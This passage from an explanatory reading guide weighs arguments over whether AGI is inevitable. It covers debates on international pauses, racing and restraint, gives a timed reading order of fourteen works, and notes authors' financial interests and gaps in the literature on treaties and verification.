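Sharpe concedes that these treaties are imperfect models for AGI. Nobody stood to profit from testing bombs in the atmosphere, and many of the agreements he cites date from 1963 to 1975, when governments may have been unusually willing to cooperate. He still concludes that the examples prove "inevitable" is a choice, not a physical law. They do refute the claim that people never hold back a technology. But a critic could accept every example and still doubt that governments would hold back AGI, which Sharpe himself says is neither easy nor guaranteed.

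He wants countries to agree in advance on warning signs that would trigger a pause. He thinks an immediate pause is neither feasible nor quite warranted yet. In the meantime, he wants developers to avoid systems that are autonomous, general and highly intelligent all at once, an idea he takes from Anthony Aguirre. AlphaFold, for example, which predicts protein structures, is intelligent without being general or autonomous.

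### The argument in the comments

The comments on Sharpe's essay are as useful to a beginner as the essay itself, because in them people who disagree about almost everything answer each other directly.

Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US, objects to Sharpe's caution. She thinks campaigners make a moratorium less realistic by calling it unrealistic, and that they should ask for everything they want. Carl Shulman, whom Sharpe had cited against an early pause, replies that campaigners should ask for an international agreement. He thinks the American and Chinese governments can stop their own companies if they believe the danger is serious. But if the United States slowed down alone, China would be closer behind it when AGI approached, and both would have less time to spend on safety.

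Larks, a commenter, suggests three ways Shulman could be wrong about a pause by one country. The other country might get so far ahead that it had more time for safety than either had before. It might feel less rushed and decide to pause too. Or it might slow down because it had been copying the leader's models and smuggling its chips. Shulman partly accepts the point about copying but still expects the gap to close. Even if he is right about a pause by one country, he has given no reason to think that a pause by both would fail.

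Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, doubts that developers face a coordination problem. A company that caused human extinction would kill its own engineers and investors, so it couldn't push the harm onto others as a factory does when it pollutes a river. He thinks the main benefits, such as higher incomes and medical cures, would also be widely shared. Each company therefore already weighs much of the harm and benefit to everyone else, and companies appear to be racing only because they disagree about the size of the risk.

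This works only if developers gain little more from AGI than other people do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that safe AGI is worth 5 to each person and a catastrophe is worth −100. An ordinary person would want AGI only if the probability of catastrophe was below 5/105, or about 5%. A developer who gains another 20 in wealth and fame would want it at any probability below 25/125, or 20%. If the probability was between 5% and 20%, the developer would build AGI against the interests of nearly everyone else, even though it would suffer the catastrophe too and agreed with them about its probability.

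Barnett's comment is also hard to reconcile with the common argument for inevitability, that rivals are trapped in a race none of them wants. If he is right, companies could stop once they were convinced that the risk was too high. In his own essay, he bases the case for inevitability on discovery and profit instead.

### Sceptics of AGI in the near future

The Effective Altruism Forum, where Sharpe's essay also appeared, has a collection called *Skepticism about near-term AGI* and a companion, *Criticism of specific accounts of imminent AGI*. They are a useful corrective for anyone who has just read *AI 2027*. As their titles indicate, though, both are about AGI arriving soon, so a reader could agree with every post and still think AGI is certain to arrive later, say in 2090.

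*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a sceptical post on the forum, complains that people who are very confident in near-term AGI often don't know that most experts disagree with them, let alone why. The same complaint applies to the beginner lists. The post notes that the typical forecast among AI experts or superforecasters, unlike that among forum members, is later than 2045, which is consistent with the surveys described earlier.

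LessWrong does have a post with Amy's question in its title, *Steelman arguments against the idea that AGI is inevitable*. (To steelman a view is to state the strongest case for it.) Its author is nearly certain that AGI is coming, and tries to imagine an intelligent critic's arguments. The best one is that progress depends on enough dedicated people having the time and money to work on a problem, so a change in society could slow it drastically. The author suggests that halving the funding for AI might move AGI from 2030 to 2060. Most of the other arguments are about how hard AGI is to build or how dangerous it would be, and the post says almost nothing about whether people could agree not to build it.

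### A reading order

The reading order below pairs defences of each premise with replies. Times are rough estimates for the whole work, or for the part the table names. The five items marked "hour" take about an hour in total, and all fourteen take about eight hours, or a full weekend.

| | Work | Date | Time | Bears on | A question to ask | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Borretti, *On Inevitability* | 2026 | 10 min | The meaning of "inevitable" | How many years without AGI would prove him right? | Hour |
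| 2 | Chalmers, *The Singularity* (the arguments for AI and the section on defeaters) | 2010 | 40 min | Possibility: defence | Does the case survive if nobody can scan a brain in enough detail? | Weekend |
| 3 | Landgrebe and Smith, *Why machines will still not rule the world* | 2026 | 60 min | Possibility: reply | Which test result would change their minds? | Weekend |
| 4 | Aschenbrenner, *Situational Awareness* (first chapter) | June 2024 | 60 min | Continued progress: defence | What happens to the forecast if spending stops growing? | Weekend |
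| 5 | Erdil, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* | April 2025 | 30 min | Continued progress: reply | Are any of his reasons for a later date also reasons to expect no AGI at all? | Weekend |
| 6 | Barnett and colleagues, *The future of AI is already written* | 2025 | 15 min | Discovery and profit: defence | In which of their examples did everyone able to build the technology try to prevent it? | Hour |
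| 7 | Drago, *Technocalvinism* | c. 2025 | 25 min | Discovery: reply | Did people in his examples prevent a technology, or change when it arrived? | Weekend |
| 8 | Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI as Normal Technology* | 2025 | 75 min | Profit: reply | Does slow adoption give a company any reason not to build AGI? | Weekend |
| 9 | Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology* (the passage on stopping AI) | January 2026 | 10 min | Rivalry: defence | What kind of enforcement would satisfy him? | Hour |
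| 10 | Katzke and Futerman, *The Manhattan Trap* | 2024 | 60 min | Rivalry: reply | What is left of the case if AGI brings no decisive military advantage? | Weekend |
| 11 | Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, *Governance of superintelligence* | 2023 | 5 min | Failure of restraint: defence | Do they mean that nobody could stop it, or that stopping it would cost too much? | Hour |
| 12 | Sharpe, *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, with the comments | May 2025 | 20 min | Failure of restraint: reply | Which of his precedents involved something that companies could sell? | Hour |
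| 13 | Grace, *Let's think about slowing down AI* | 2022 | 60 min | Failure of restraint: reply | If people delayed AGI by fifty years, would she have been right? | Weekend |
| 14 | O'Sullivan, *The Politics Of Superintelligence* | c. 2025 | 20 min | Whether belief makes AGI more likely | What would the companies have done if nobody had believed them? | Weekend |

The hour-long route leaves out whether AGI is possible and whether progress will continue, because someone in Amy's position already expects AGI and wants to know whether anybody could stop it. For readers who doubt that machines could ever match people, Chalmers is a recommended addition and takes another 40 minutes. The hour-long route also has no full reply to the argument from discovery, though Borretti and Sharpe both answer parts of it. Drago is the recommended addition for anyone with another 25 minutes.

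Item 6 defends two premises and is short enough to reread before starting Narayanan and Kapoor, who write mostly about how businesses adopt AI. They pair less well with item 6 than Drago does, because they don't try to show that companies won't build AGI.

For more on rivalry, readers can turn to *The Hopium Wars*, which attacks the plan, which Amodei has supported, for democracies to gain a clear lead in powerful AI. *Against racing to AGI* questions whether the winner of a race could dominate the losers completely. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* suits readers comfortable with mathematical models. In its model, companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. Once the market exceeds a certain size, they race even though they would be better off on average if AGI never came.

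### Works that have dated

Some of the most popular introductions are older than the systems they are supposed to explain. Urban's *The AI Revolution* (2015) uses historical analogies to explain why progress might suddenly accelerate, and BlueDot still required it in the earlier version of AGI Strategy. It remains an entertaining account of the idea, but it is too old to show how fast AI has improved since. Pueyo's *The Most Important Time in History Is Now* covers the more recent jump from high-school to PhD-level performance. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* is a better companion to either, because it includes measurements and explains how METR made them.

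The discussion of the steelman post on LessWrong, by contrast, now seems to underestimate AI progress. One commenter wrote that progress had stalled since GPT-3 because no model had been much better in the following 16 months. Anyone reading the post now should also look at Epoch's index. The argument about society and funding doesn't depend on the state of AI at the time and is still worth considering.

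Aschenbrenner's essay is only two years old, but readers can already check some of its predictions because it gives dates for them. 80,000 Hours thinks the essay's quantitative predictions have roughly come true so far. Erdil expected AI revenue's rapid growth to slow. That has not yet happened at Anthropic, although OpenAI has missed its own targets. Both essays are best read alongside the companies' latest accounts.

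Chalmers wrote before modern language models existed, but this matters less because his argument doesn't depend on a particular method. Readers should not take his discussion of brain emulation as a description of what companies are doing.

Other works are out of date because people changed their positions. Grace wrote in 2022 that people worried about extinction had historically dismissed the idea of actively slowing AI. By the end of 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were both proposing limits on the pace of AI development. The 2023 OpenAI statement is therefore best read with *People must remain in control of the future*, and *The Adolescence of Technology* with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

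### Authors with something to sell

Several defenders of the premises make money from AI: Amodei at Anthropic, Altman and Brockman at OpenAI, and Barnett and his co-authors at Mechanize. Aschenbrenner later started an investment fund that bets on AI. Their critics have fewer such ties, but Drago co-founded an AI start-up, and Narayanan and Kapoor have written a book that is sceptical of many claims about AI.

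When an executive appears as an expert, newcomers can easily miss the financial interest. Under the heading "What leaders are saying", BlueDot's pages for both of its courses quote Amodei's forecast that AI could surpass almost all humans at almost everything shortly after 2027. The pages identify him as Anthropic's chief executive but don't mention that such forecasts help his company attract investors. The AGI Strategy page balances this a little by quoting David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, who finds OpenAI's stated mission of creating AGI unsettling.

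Non-profits have interests too. The steelman post points out that a charity working on AI risk may attract donors by predicting AGI, just as a chip maker may attract customers. BlueDot, which has raised $73.5 million, and 80,000 Hours both encourage people to take up careers in the field, which would make little sense if AGI were centuries away. The website Clearer Thinking republished Hastings-Woodhouse's essay with a notice of a paid partnership and an invitation to a free AI course. Beginners needn't skip these authors, most of whom are open about their connections, but those who read nothing else would hear very little from anyone whose work doesn't depend on AGI being important.

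### Where there is no good introduction

The hardest premise to read about is that no law, treaty or shared restraint would hold. Its defence in the table above is a five-minute statement by a company. Amodei gives it a passage, and Barnett and colleagues give it a few historical examples. None of them takes a detailed treaty proposal, with inspections and penalties, and shows step by step how it would fail. An essay that did this would have to deal with secret data centres, better algorithms and governments that disagree about the danger. For now, a beginner has to piece the argument together from academic papers. Rendall and colleagues' *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* is the best place to start.

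Beginners also lack an accessible account of how an agreement on AGI could be verified. Sharpe mentions that checking one would probably be much harder than counting missile silos, but he doesn't explain how anyone might do it. Yonadav Shavit's proposal for checking what chips have been used for is a technical paper. A ten-minute explanation of what inspectors could and couldn't find out would help newcomers more than another forecast.

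Most of the available introductions to the subject of profit are by companies that need investors or by critics of those companies. A beginner has to read both sides on the history of restraint, because each side has picked its own examples.

The major surveys described earlier did not include a question about how likely AGI would be under a seriously enforced ban, so there is also no survey to give a beginner who wants that number. Amy's question about whether people could simply decide not to build AGI was close to this one.
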